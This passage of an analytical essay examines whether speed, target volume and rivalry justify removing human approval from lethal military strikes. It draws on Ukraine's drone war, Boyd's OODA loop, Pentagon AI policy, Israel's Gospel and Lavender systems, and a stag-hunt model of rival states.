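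Those decisions outnumber hits, because many drones miss. In October 2026 the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's military, flew about 151,500 strike sorties and hit 64,807 targets, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). That is 2.3 sorties per hit. If other units needed as many sorties per hit, Ukrainian crews flew about 19,400 strike sorties a day that month.

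They could do this because nearly every attack drone has its own pilot to approve the target. An FPV pilot judges only the target in front of him, while an officer at a headquarters must review nominations from many units. Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators in 2025, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Even if only those 5,000 were flying, 19,400 sorties a day would come to about four each. This is strong evidence against the volume claim for attacks on land. A force can strike thousands of targets a day with a person choosing nearly every one, if it has enough pilots.

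It is unclear how well pilots choose their targets. Specialists verify each hit from video after the strike, which establishes that a drone hit something and roughly what it was, but they don't check whether the pilot had good grounds to attack. Crews earn points for confirmed strikes, which they exchange for drones and other equipment, but they earn nothing for turning away from a doubtful target. Targets can also be hard to identify. CSIS says many crews still use low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable, and both armies put out inflatable tanks and other decoys. The ministry publishes no count of attacks that pilots called off or of targets they misidentified.

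Smith points out in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that Ukraine faces one real restraint, because its errors that kill civilians mostly kill Ukrainians. This gives its commanders a reason to care about accuracy that an army fighting on foreign soil would not have.

### Do the targets exceed what people can review?

A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief draws the opposite lesson from Ukraine. It argues that humans may stay in the loop in name only, because there are more targets than any operator can review. Its main example is Avengers, Ukrainian software that searches video from drones and cameras and identifies up to 12,000 Russian assets a week. People then have to validate the targets and decide which ones to strike with scarce munitions.

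But an army could manage 12,000 a week. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have nearly 17 minutes for each. It is also fewer than the roughly 15,700 targets that Ukrainian drones hit in an average week of 2025. The authors don't say how many people review the output of Avengers or how long they take, so their argument may still hold in a particular headquarters where, for example, two tired analysts have to review the whole list.

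They have better evidence for the shortage of people. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week. Frontline units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should, and some have only 30. When Fedorov took office, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation.

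These losses strain approval in a different way than a long target list does. An FPV pilot both approves attacks and flies them, so when he dies, his unit's drones stay on the ground and Russian vehicles get through. This gives Ukraine a strong reason to get more attacks out of each remaining pilot. Whether that means giving up per-engagement approval depends on which part of the pilot's work the machine takes over.

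### Jamming, missing pilots and tempo

Of the three pressures pushing Ukraine towards autonomy, jamming is the best documented for terminal guidance. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that the spread of jammers along the front has forced pilots to rely on AI aboard their drones. One pilot said that a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away would have been impossible without AI. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean institute, judged that Russian electronic warfare had failed to keep pace by mid-2026, because a drone that guides itself has no radio link to jam.

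CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Many of its sources make and sell these systems, so the figures may be too high, but even half that improvement would save a great many drones. The pilot has already chosen the target when the software takes over. The technology is also new. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built or ordered that year. Vyriy Drone, a large drone maker, announced mass production of FPVs with terminal guidance only in September 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The guidance system's developer then expected most frontline drones to have something similar within six to nine months.

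The second pressure is Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim was to replace people in direct combat with unmanned systems, because Russia has far more men. Terminal guidance also helps, since a soldier can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV by hand takes many hours of practice.

The danger to pilots, however, does not by itself justify taking the decision away from them, because some can leave the front and still choose each target. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone whose operators steer it by satellite internet and "could be anywhere in Ukraine". Fibre-optic drones also keep the pilot in control, even under jamming, because they trail a thin cable instead of using radio. Neither suits every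 mission, since a cable limits how far a drone can fly and satellite equipment adds cost and weight to a drone that may fly only once.

There is much less evidence that tempo, the third pressure, is driving autonomy in attack. Speed matters once the drone is diving at a moving vehicle, because a pilot who sees the road two seconds late cannot steer accurately. By then, though, he has already decided to attack, so the delay affects his steering rather than that decision. Software such as Avengers speeds up the search for targets, and Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without approval for each interception. Neither shows that Ukrainian attack pilots are losing to Russian ones because they stop to choose a target.

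Jamming could still push an army beyond terminal guidance. If the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or select a target itself. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that in about the middle of 2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Even if his account is accurate, it would not prove that jamming forced the drones to select their own targets, because they reportedly cut the link themselves.

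Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance its factories mass-produce. The official position may have little legal force. Researcher Kateryna Bondar, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, says the government has only a white paper on military AI, which is not legally binding.

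### How many armed drones has one person directed?

The word "swarm" can mean anything from three drones that share a task to hundreds that reorganise themselves when some crash. RUSI prefers the phrase "single operator, multi-platform" for what current technology can do, and says swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine. Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, used 117 partly autonomous drones, but that total doesn't show how many each pilot controlled.

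Trials have involved the largest numbers of drones. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and in October 2016 three American fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, which made decisions together without a lead drone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went further with OFFSET, a programme that studied how people could work with large groups of robots in cities. According to Centrum.cz, two test systems operated together with more than 300 platforms, including small ground vehicles as well as drones, in the final experiment, which DARPA reported in December 2021. Operators directed them with tablets, phones and virtual or augmented reality. Several operators shared the work, and the experiment did not test an armed attack. OFFSET therefore shows that software can coordinate hundreds of machines, but not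 how many attacks one person can judge.

Drone groups used in combat are far smaller. Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer, first to lay mines and later to attack. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on it. One officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once. The company had tested groups of up to 25 and was preparing to test 100. A planner, a navigator and an operator run a group that would otherwise need nine people.

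As of September 2025, the largest group of armed drones that one operator was publicly known to have directed in combat was eight, and he had two colleagues helping him. Larger groups may have flown since. In a filing to American regulators before it sold shares, Swarmer described technology that lets one operator control dozens or hundreds of platforms, according to RazomUA's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. The filing also mentions data from more than 100,000 combat missions, but those missions did not necessarily involve swarms.

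Who authorises a Swarmer attack is less clear than the crew list suggests. The company's chief executive says the operator marks a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone then scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, while the others decide exactly when to drop their bombs. If the operator sees the trench on his screen before giving the order, he has approved that target and the drones decide only the timing. If he gives the order first and it covers whatever the scout finds, he has approved an area, and, as Smith puts it, "anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked".

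In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software chose its own target. It flew over a test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

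The drone had a working link throughout, so someone could have approved the strike on the vehicle. The test showed that a small aircraft can carry software that selects a target, which would matter if jamming cut the link. It did not show that software needed to make the selection, or that the drone could tell an enemy vehicle from a farmer's tractor, because the organisers controlled what was on the range. Weapons that find their own targets are also not entirely new. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radars on its own since the 1990s, but it detects them by their transmissions, a signal that an engineering vehicle does not emit.

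### Approving targets without steering every drone

Governments and companies want one operator to direct many drones because they cannot train a pilot for each. Britain has promised AI-enabled swarms in its Defence Investment Plan, and RUSI thinks one operator could already control 100 drones. American engineers have launched 20 drones from a single ground robot in a project on remote mine clearance. Operators could still approve each engagement, because pilots spend most of their time flying rather than deciding whether to attack.

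Ukraine is already separating these two tasks in its supply flights. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes drones that take off one after another and fly to a set point without GPS. The operator marks an area on the map, and software plans routes that avoid collisions. He can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system helped the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its deliveries within a month.

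An attack unit could work the same way. Suppose a drone needs 15 minutes to reach the target area and then three minutes of a pilot's attention to find, check and strike a target. A pilot who flies the whole route can carry out about three attacks an hour. If the drones fly the first 15 minutes on their own, he can carry out 20 an hour and still look at each target before he locks on. By the fan-out formula, he can handle six drones at once. The unit would have to stagger the launches, because if six drones arrived together, the last would circle for 15 minutes and might run out of battery.

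Under this arrangement, one person who spent three minutes on each approval would need five hours to approve targets for 100 drones. If all 100 had to strike within half an hour, the unit would need ten approvers, a tenth of the pilots it would need to fly every drone by hand. A single operator could meet that deadline only by spending 18 seconds on each target, or by approving an area and letting the drones choose what to attack inside it.

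## How much of the tempo is imposed by the enemy, and how much is chosen?

An operator with 100 drones who must finish within half an hour has only 18 seconds for each target. The enemy may have imposed that limit, because its column will reach a forest in 30 minutes. Or a commander may have chosen it, because his service taught him that quick attacks win. Speed is a reason to drop human approval only when the enemy imposes the deadline, because a force that chose its own deadline can choose a longer one.

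### Boyd's loop and the doctrine of tempo

American officers owe much of their belief in speed to John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot who turned to the theory of war in the 1970s. He devised the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) and described a fight as a contest between two sides that each repeat it. To orient is to work out what the situation means. Suppose one battalion completes the loop in half an hour and its opponent needs an hour. By the time the slower commander gives an order, the faster battalion has moved, and the order deals with a situation that no longer exists. After a few rounds, the slower commander's units are reacting to outdated information and have stopped working together. In his briefing *Patterns of Conflict* (1986), Boyd advised commanders to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries".

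The US Army put similar ideas into its main field manual in 1982, and the Marine Corps followed in 1989 with a short book, *Warfighting*. Both taught manoeuvre, in which a force acts so quickly and unexpectedly that the enemy can no longer respond coherently. According to *Warfighting*, whoever decides consistently faster gains "a tremendous, often decisive advantage". The current edition also tells officers not to rush when they have time, as in deliberate planning.

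This doctrine gives less support for dropping human approval than its place in the debate suggests. Boyd and the manuals are mostly concerned with decisions about where to send forces next. A division can make those decisions faster than its opponent while its officers still spend twenty minutes on each air strike. Boyd's followers also offered manoeuvre as an alternative to wearing an enemy down target by target. The US Army uses Boyd's vocabulary to describe its goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, but that goal suits the target-by-target war he wanted to avoid.

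Boyd did not think speed was enough, either. In his later diagrams, orientation is the largest part of the loop. It includes a fighter's culture, training and past experience, and it shapes what he notices. If he has misread the situation, going round the loop faster only makes him act on the mistake sooner. A quicker decision would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who believed that a climbing airliner was diving at them.

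### The demand for minutes came before AI

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews drove Scud missile launchers out of hiding, fired at Israel or Saudi Arabia, and left within minutes. Coalition pilots saw missiles rise 42 times but could locate the launcher well enough to attack only eight times. A survey that the Air Force commissioned after the war found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

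Around 2000, Air Force leaders responded by aiming to strike moving targets within minutes of finding them, preferably in under ten. They planned to do it with drones, better sensors and data links, since nothing like Maven existed. The demand for speed is therefore older than AI targeting, and it began with an enemy who did impose the tempo. But the pilots' problem had been finding the launchers, not waiting for permission to strike.

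The Air Force soon showed that it could strike in minutes. On 7 April 2003, a B-1 bomber crew over Iraq received the coordinates of a building in Baghdad where intelligence placed Saddam Hussein, and bombed it 12 minutes later. Saddam survived, and Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombs killed 18 civilians. A faster attack might have killed him if he had just left, but if he was never there, only a better check of the tip could have saved the civilians.

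### Is the loop becoming "predict-act"?

At the US Army War College, White (2026) argues that software is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line, which he calls "predict-act". First, software merges observing and orienting, as in the F-35 fighter, which combines radar, infrared and data from other aircraft into one picture in the pilot's helmet. Next, software forecasts what the enemy will do. In the last stage, the system acts by itself whenever its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold. A person sets that threshold in advance but no longer decides on each attack.

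This worries White. A system can act on a prediction without any explanation of why the enemy is doing something, so an enemy who learns what triggers it can feed it false signals. Two such systems facing each other could turn a false alarm into a battle within seconds. He compares this to 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and erased roughly a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. He wants commanders to require near-certain predictions from the machine in a tense crisis, and to accept less certainty only in fast defensive fighting.

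White attributes the change to "tactical necessity", but some of his examples fit that description better than others. Missiles do force Phalanx and Aegis to react quickly. Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones is a response to jamming, and it usually starts only after the pilot has chosen a target. White also mentions software that predicts days in advance where an enemy will dig in. The enemy isn't forcing a quick decision in that case, and an early forecast gives a staff more time to think if the commander lets them use it.

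Readers of the essay objected to its account of Boyd. One argued that a fused picture only improves observation, because orientation includes the willingness to discard a picture that no longer fits. These objections are website comments, but they agree with Boyd's own diagrams. They also point to the practical risk that a staff will measure how fast it receives a picture and assume it has understood the situation equally fast.

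### Speed as a policy goal

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy that makes speed a goal for the whole Pentagon. "Speed wins," he writes in the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), and he tells officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment presumably means how well an AI system does what its users intend. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said that "speed dominates", according to Air University. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

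Most of the memorandum concerns how quickly the Pentagon buys and installs software. The Pentagon wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and the memorandum creates a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules. Neither measure limits how long an officer can spend on each target.

Some of it reaches into operations. One of its seven lead projects will build AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and every lead project must report its operational cycle time each month. The public text sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and does not require a count of mistaken nominations. A manager who must report cycle time but not mistaken nominations has a reason to shorten reviews, whatever the enemy is doing. Hegseth also orders a budget review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives staffs little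 reason to test how well people manage without it.

The memorandum directs the services to use AI to "compound the lethality of our military" but gives no figure. Other programmes have had numerical goals. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, describes ATLAS, an Army project to help armoured vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The enemy does force tank crews to act fast, because the first to hit usually survives. But the Army's goal is measured against its own older process. To show that the enemy requires that pace, the Army would have to say how long an opposing crew takes to fire. Similarly, no published account derives the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour from the number of targets a particular enemy would present or how long they would stay in view.

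Goals of this kind can lower the standard for what counts as a target. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, recall that American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by body count. This encouraged units to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and soldiers came to treat almost anyone in local dress as a suspect. The commanders, not the Viet Cong, had chosen that measure. Renic and Schwarz see the same danger in later American drone strikes, which began with confirmed senior terrorists and spread to people of little importance as the killing became routine. Neither case depended on AI, so other pressures can also lead a force to attack more people on weaker grounds.

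### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed accounts of AI target nomination in a war come from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They concern Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which rates people. Both are decision-support systems, since neither fires a weapon.

The figures usually cited for Gospel are 50 targets a year in Gaza before such systems and 100 a day with them, about 730 times as many. Common Dreams attributes them to an unnamed source, but Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, had given the same numbers on the record in an interview before the war. He added that the military attacked about half of those targets.

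People can judge a hundred nominations a day. Five approvers working eight-hour shifts would have 24 minutes for each. The war itself was much faster. By its own count, the Israeli military bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 540 a day. Even at that pace, 20 approvers on duty at all times would have had 54 minutes for each target.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which draws on seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence, explains some of this pace. The military classed 1,329 of those 2,687 targets as "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks and public buildings. Several sources said the military hit them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The head of the air force staff told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target. On either account, the military could usually still hit a tower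 block a day later, though the people or equipment inside may be gone by then.

The sources also describe pressure from senior officers. One said a senior officer had told his staff to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible", and that the military sometimes bombed a wide area around a phone signal "to save time" instead of locating it more exactly. Another said analysts felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. If these accounts are right, the hurry came largely from Israeli commanders.

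Abraham (2024) made Lavender public in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the same magazine based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The length of such a list depends on the score at which analysts treat a person as a suspect, and lowering it adds thousands of names overnight even if no new fighters have joined Hamas.

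The officers said a check had found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were listed by mistake. Fortune (2024) notes that the system's data included some civil defence workers, whose habits may resemble those of militants.

The 20-second figure comes from one of the six, who said he spent about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. He also said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", according to a summary of his account in Longreads (2024). A source called B. told Abraham that the check took "just a few seconds", Common Dreams reports. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had never belonged to Hamas. Abraham also reports that superiors shouted at officers for more targets when the existing ones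 ran out.

Many outlets have repeated these claims, but most of the reports go back to Abraham's article in *+972* and *Local Call*, so the claims can look better confirmed than they are. None of his sources is named, and Fortune said it could not verify their accounts. But they are not all critics of the war. Abraham told GIJN that some want Israelis to know what is happening, while others talk openly because they think everything the military does in this war is justified. The second group has less reason to exaggerate the military's carelessness.

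The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of this. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it could attack. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists. In a later account of its technology, the IDF says that operational commanders approve strikes and that neither analysts nor software can do so. It adds that its procedures forbid striking a whole category of targets without assessing each one.

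The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Someone who looks at one man's file for 20 seconds has made an individual assessment, though a poor one. The officers who spoke to Abraham worked in intelligence, so a commander may have made another check after theirs. But the IDF has not published how long either step took or how many nominations its commanders refused, and those figures would be better evidence than a description of the procedure.

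### How more nominations make approval look slow

Critics of these systems think the software helps create the shortage of time that its supporters complain about.

Suppose a headquarters receives ten target nominations a day, and each takes one of its five approvers half an hour to review. That is five hours of work for people with 40 hours between them, so approval easily keeps up. The headquarters then installs software that nominates 1,000 targets a day, although the enemy is doing nothing different. The approvers still take half an hour over each target and get through 80, so the backlog grows by 920 a day. Each approval takes as long as before, but approval is now by far the slowest step, and anyone reporting on the kill chain will call it the bottleneck. Someone then proposes a simpler check, which would have to take no more than 2.4 minutes per target to clear all 1,000 each day.

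In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham describes a 2021 book by a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit. Writing two years before the war, the general wanted a machine that could generate thousands of targets. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them, in a passage that Progressive Hub reprints. In the war's early weeks, according to Abraham's sources, the military gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists.

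Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, argue that Gospel's purpose from the start was to produce more targets: "Target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems." They add that people working with a machine under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction. Schwarz had argued earlier that a system that keeps suggesting actions will "produce a sense of urgency" even when outside events are not urgent. She also notes that operators need time to learn when a system is likely to fail, and that frequent updates keep making that knowledge outdated. Hegseth's 30-day schedule for new models could make that problem worse.

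Social pressure may also push officers to approve targets quickly. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by undergraduate Anisha Mohammed in the Oxford Political Review, suggests that once a system presents targets with high confidence, officers who disagree look reckless and those who delay look incompetent. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written for the National Defense University in Washington, describes the result as a shift from decision-maker to supervisor, in which a person keeps the authority to refuse but has less and less time to use it. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the person's remaining role "nominal input".

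The argument is weakest in claiming that a backlog of targets leads to less thorough checks. No public document shows a military relaxing its approval rules because software had produced too many targets. A simpler explanation for Gaza is that commanders chose to loosen the limits on civilian harm after the 7 October attack, as +972 Magazine's sources say they did. They might have done so without the software. Renic and Schwarz themselves say Israel renounced restraint in targeting, though they think fast nomination systems would make restraint difficult for any army. Y.S. also complained that people were too slow at *finding* targets, so at least part of the bottleneck he described existed before the machine he wanted.

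The critics have a stronger argument about the remedy. In the example above, the headquarters could use software to rank the 1,000 nominations and send only the best 80 to the approvers. It would lose the chance to strike the other 920, but it could still attack up to eight times as many targets as before. A proponent then has to show that some of those 920 mattered and could not wait until the next day.

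### When the enemy does set the clock

Some targets have to be struck quickly, before the enemy moves them. A mobile launcher that has just fired will leave as soon as its crew can pack up, and it may fire again the next day at a city. Nearly a third of the targets that American forces had struck in Iran by early April 2026 were unplanned, but they may not all have been fleeting, since planners can also discover fixed targets, such as warehouses, during a war.

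Infantry under fire have even less time. If a machine gun has pinned down a platoon, each minute of delay may get someone killed, and that urgency comes from the enemy, not from policy in Washington. Even so, when American troops call for an air strike, a trained controller, usually on the ground near the fighting, describes the target to the pilot and then clears him to attack. Under the two stricter types of control, the controller clears every attack separately. A third type lets him clear several at once, within limits that he sets. Commanders choose among the three partly by how likely a mistake is to hit their own troops. An enemy can therefore force American troops to act quickly without making them give up approval of each engagement.

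Real urgency can also rush decisions that are not urgent. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship took off early to help troops in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. They confused a hospital on that list with a building a few hundred metres away, and attacked the hospital although nobody was firing from it, killing 42 people.

The third case is a person who will be in a known place only briefly, such as a commander visiting a house. The time to strike may be short, but any estimate of it depends on a guess about when he will leave and sometimes about whether he is there at all. A wrong guess can make a strike look more urgent than it is, as in the 2003 bombing in Baghdad. A force that already has a file on the man can decide in advance whether he is a lawful target, and use the minutes it has to find out who else is in the house.

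### A test for forced and chosen tempo

To tell whether the enemy has forced a deadline, one can start by asking for the event that will end the chance to strike, such as a missile arriving or a truck driving off. If nobody can name one, or if the event is a shift change or a daily target for strikes, the force has chosen its own tempo. If the enemy or physics does control the event, it fixes the engagement window, *W*. Sending the order and getting a weapon to the target take a further time, *f*. The longest that a person could spend on approval is then

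*W* − *f*

If a force gives its approvers less time than the enemy leaves them, the force has chosen that shortfall. Time spent on questions the force could have settled beforehand should not count as imposed by the enemy either, because the enemy did not make it wait to settle them.

Suppose a drone spots a missile launcher that has just fired in open desert. The crew will drive away in ten minutes, and an aircraft needs six minutes to receive the order and hit the launcher, which leaves at most four minutes for approval. Officers can decide beforehand that such launchers are lawful targets and who may approve an attack. The approver then has to confirm only that the vehicle is a launcher and that no civilians are near it, which may well fit into four minutes. A person can therefore approve the strike even though the enemy forces the tempo. If the commander allows only 30 seconds for approval,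 the enemy still imposed the four-minute limit, but the commander chose to cut it by three and a half minutes.

Abraham reports that after Lavender marked a man as a junior member of Hamas, the military used another system to alert officers when he came home, and often bombed the house at night with his family inside. Whether the man belongs to Hamas does not depend on whether he is at home, and his name may have been on the list for weeks. But who is in the house can change within the hour, so someone has to check that shortly before the strike. The chance to strike ends when he goes out, though it will probably return the next night. If the officers' account is right, then, the 20 seconds they spent on his identity were almost entirely a matter of choice.

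Israel's best reply is that it was under rocket fire, and that a fighter who sleeps at home tonight may be in a tunnel tomorrow. That is a good reason to hurry if the man commands a rocket unit. But Fortune reports that the officers said most people on the list were of little importance. With twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about five and a half weeks, and reviewing only the 5,000 most important would have taken just over five days.

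## Must an army drop human approval because its opponent might?

An army whose enemy has its own targeting software may feel less free to take its time than Israel was with Lavender's list. Its officers could spend half an hour on each target, but they might worry that the enemy's machines would strike first in that time. According to the competition claim, this worry is a reason to give up human approval.

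### Where the fear comes from

While Robert Work was deputy secretary of defense, he said that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, except against things that move faster than a person can react, but he suspected that other countries would. The NZ Herald reported him saying that authoritarian governments might like weapons that act alone because such weapons keep the power to act in a few leaders' hands. A dictator could have that motive even in a slow war. After leaving office, Work asked "at what point is the human an impediment?" when speaking about war at machine speed to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom.

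By 2021 he was predicting "a decisive advantage" for the side with the best algorithms, according to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021). But in the contest Axios describes, younger officers with AI did better than more experienced ones. This supports the milder conclusion that armies have reason to keep their officers and give them good software.

In a 2017 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded an AI company, used the old word *hyperwar* for a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. They expected the side with the more autonomous loop to have the decisive advantage. Their evidence is two fictional battles. In the first, a swarm of drones wrecks an American destroyer after a cyber attack has disabled its defences. In the second, set in 2027, software stops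 the cyber attack and warns the crew, and the captain releases a defensive swarm. Both stories are about defence against machines, and in the second a person still gives the order, though only once for the whole battle.

Allen and Husain also had a stake, since Allen sat on the board of Husain's company. In a second essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, they wrote that hyperwar's speed would come "in almost equal parts" from faster intelligence analysis and software that helps commanders decide. An army can have both and still ask a person to approve each strike.

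Some writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) explains that they think commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in each decision. These writers were more impressed by the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, than by any war, and PLA strategists concluded from it that AI could take on an integral role in command. But Go players can see the whole board and know what every stone is, while a commander has incomplete information and can mistake a school for a military target.

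The 2026 contributor to The Cipher Brief begins more cautiously than Kendall, who said flatly that a side with a human in the loop will lose. He writes that America's adversaries "may not accept" the limit of human speed, and that their loop will run far faster if they remove the person. By the end of the essay he has dropped the condition and writes that the adversaries "are not waiting for us to decide".

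### The game between two rivals

Suppose two countries each choose whether to keep human approval of attacks or drop it. The table shows one country's score for each result, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other country's scores mirror these.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps approval | 4 | 1 |
| Country drops approval | 3 | 2 |

Two rival countries do best if both keep human approval, since each then makes fewer mistakes and runs less risk of a war that nobody ordered. A country that drops approval alone wins more engagements but suffers from its machines' errors. The worst result for a country is to keep approval while its rival drops it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither country gains by dropping approval if it trusts the other to keep it, so the only reason to drop it is fear that the other will.

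If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps approval, keeping it is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping approval is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. On these scores, an army does better by dropping approval only if its rival is more likely than not to drop it.

The answer depends heavily on how bad it is to be the slower side. If the slower side loses the war, and its score is −6 instead of 1, a country has reason to drop approval when the chance that its rival will do so is just over one in nine. If the slower side only loses a few more guns, and its score is 1.8, that chance has to exceed five in six. If the score is above 2, a country should keep approval whatever its rival does. A proponent of dropping approval can also dispute the score of 3 for being the only fast side. If that score were 5,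 each country would drop approval even if it were certain that the other would keep it, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

The competition claim therefore holds only if deciding faster determines who wins, the machine is accurate enough for its speed to be worth having, and the rival already delegates approval to machines or is likely to.

### What a minute of approval costs

Suppose two howitzers are 20 km apart, each with a drone searching for the other. Once a drone found the enemy gun, the staff would need 60 seconds to work out its position, an officer would need 60 seconds to approve the attack, the crew would need 90 seconds to receive the order and aim, and the shell would fly for 60 seconds. The time from detection to impact would be 270 seconds with approval and 210 without, so approval would take up 22 per cent of the total.

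If both drones find their targets at the same instant, that minute decides the duel. The shell from the side that did not wait lands after 210 seconds, just as the other crew is ready to fire. But two drones will seldom succeed at the same instant. Suppose each is equally likely to find its target at any moment in a search lasting up to *S* minutes, and only one side waits for approval, which takes *d* minutes. As long as *d* is no larger than *S*, the chance that the side that waits still lands its shell first is

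(1 − *d*/*S*)² / 2

| Search lasts up to | One-minute approval | Five-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32% | 0% |
| 20 minutes | 45% | 28% |
| 60 minutes | 48% | 42% |

Without the delay, the side that waits for approval would have a 50 per cent chance of landing its shell first. If each side needs up to an hour to find the other's gun, a one-minute approval lowers that chance by less than two percentage points. Better drones would make a much bigger difference. If the side that waits needs at most 30 minutes to find the enemy gun, while its enemy needs up to an hour, it lands its shell first 73 per cent of the time, even with the minute spent on approval.

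The model leaves out misses and guns that move, and all its times are assumptions. It still shows that the speed of approval is decisive when both sides find each other within a few minutes, as tanks or fighter aircraft often do. Approval takes up a smaller share of the total time when a weapon has far to travel. An attack drone needs almost seven minutes to fly 10 km at 25 metres per second, and a cruise missile needs nearly an hour to fly 800 km at 240 metres per second. The competition claim is strongest in computer networks, where malicious code arrives almost at once and human approval can take up nearly all of the time.

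Being faster than one's allies can also be a handicap. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, and the other waits for a person to approve. The result is a delayed strike, duplicated surveillance and wasted fuel. She reports that NATO officials have acknowledged a real version of this problem, which arises because member states apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems. She concludes that speed is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for advantage".

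### Is the machine accurate enough?

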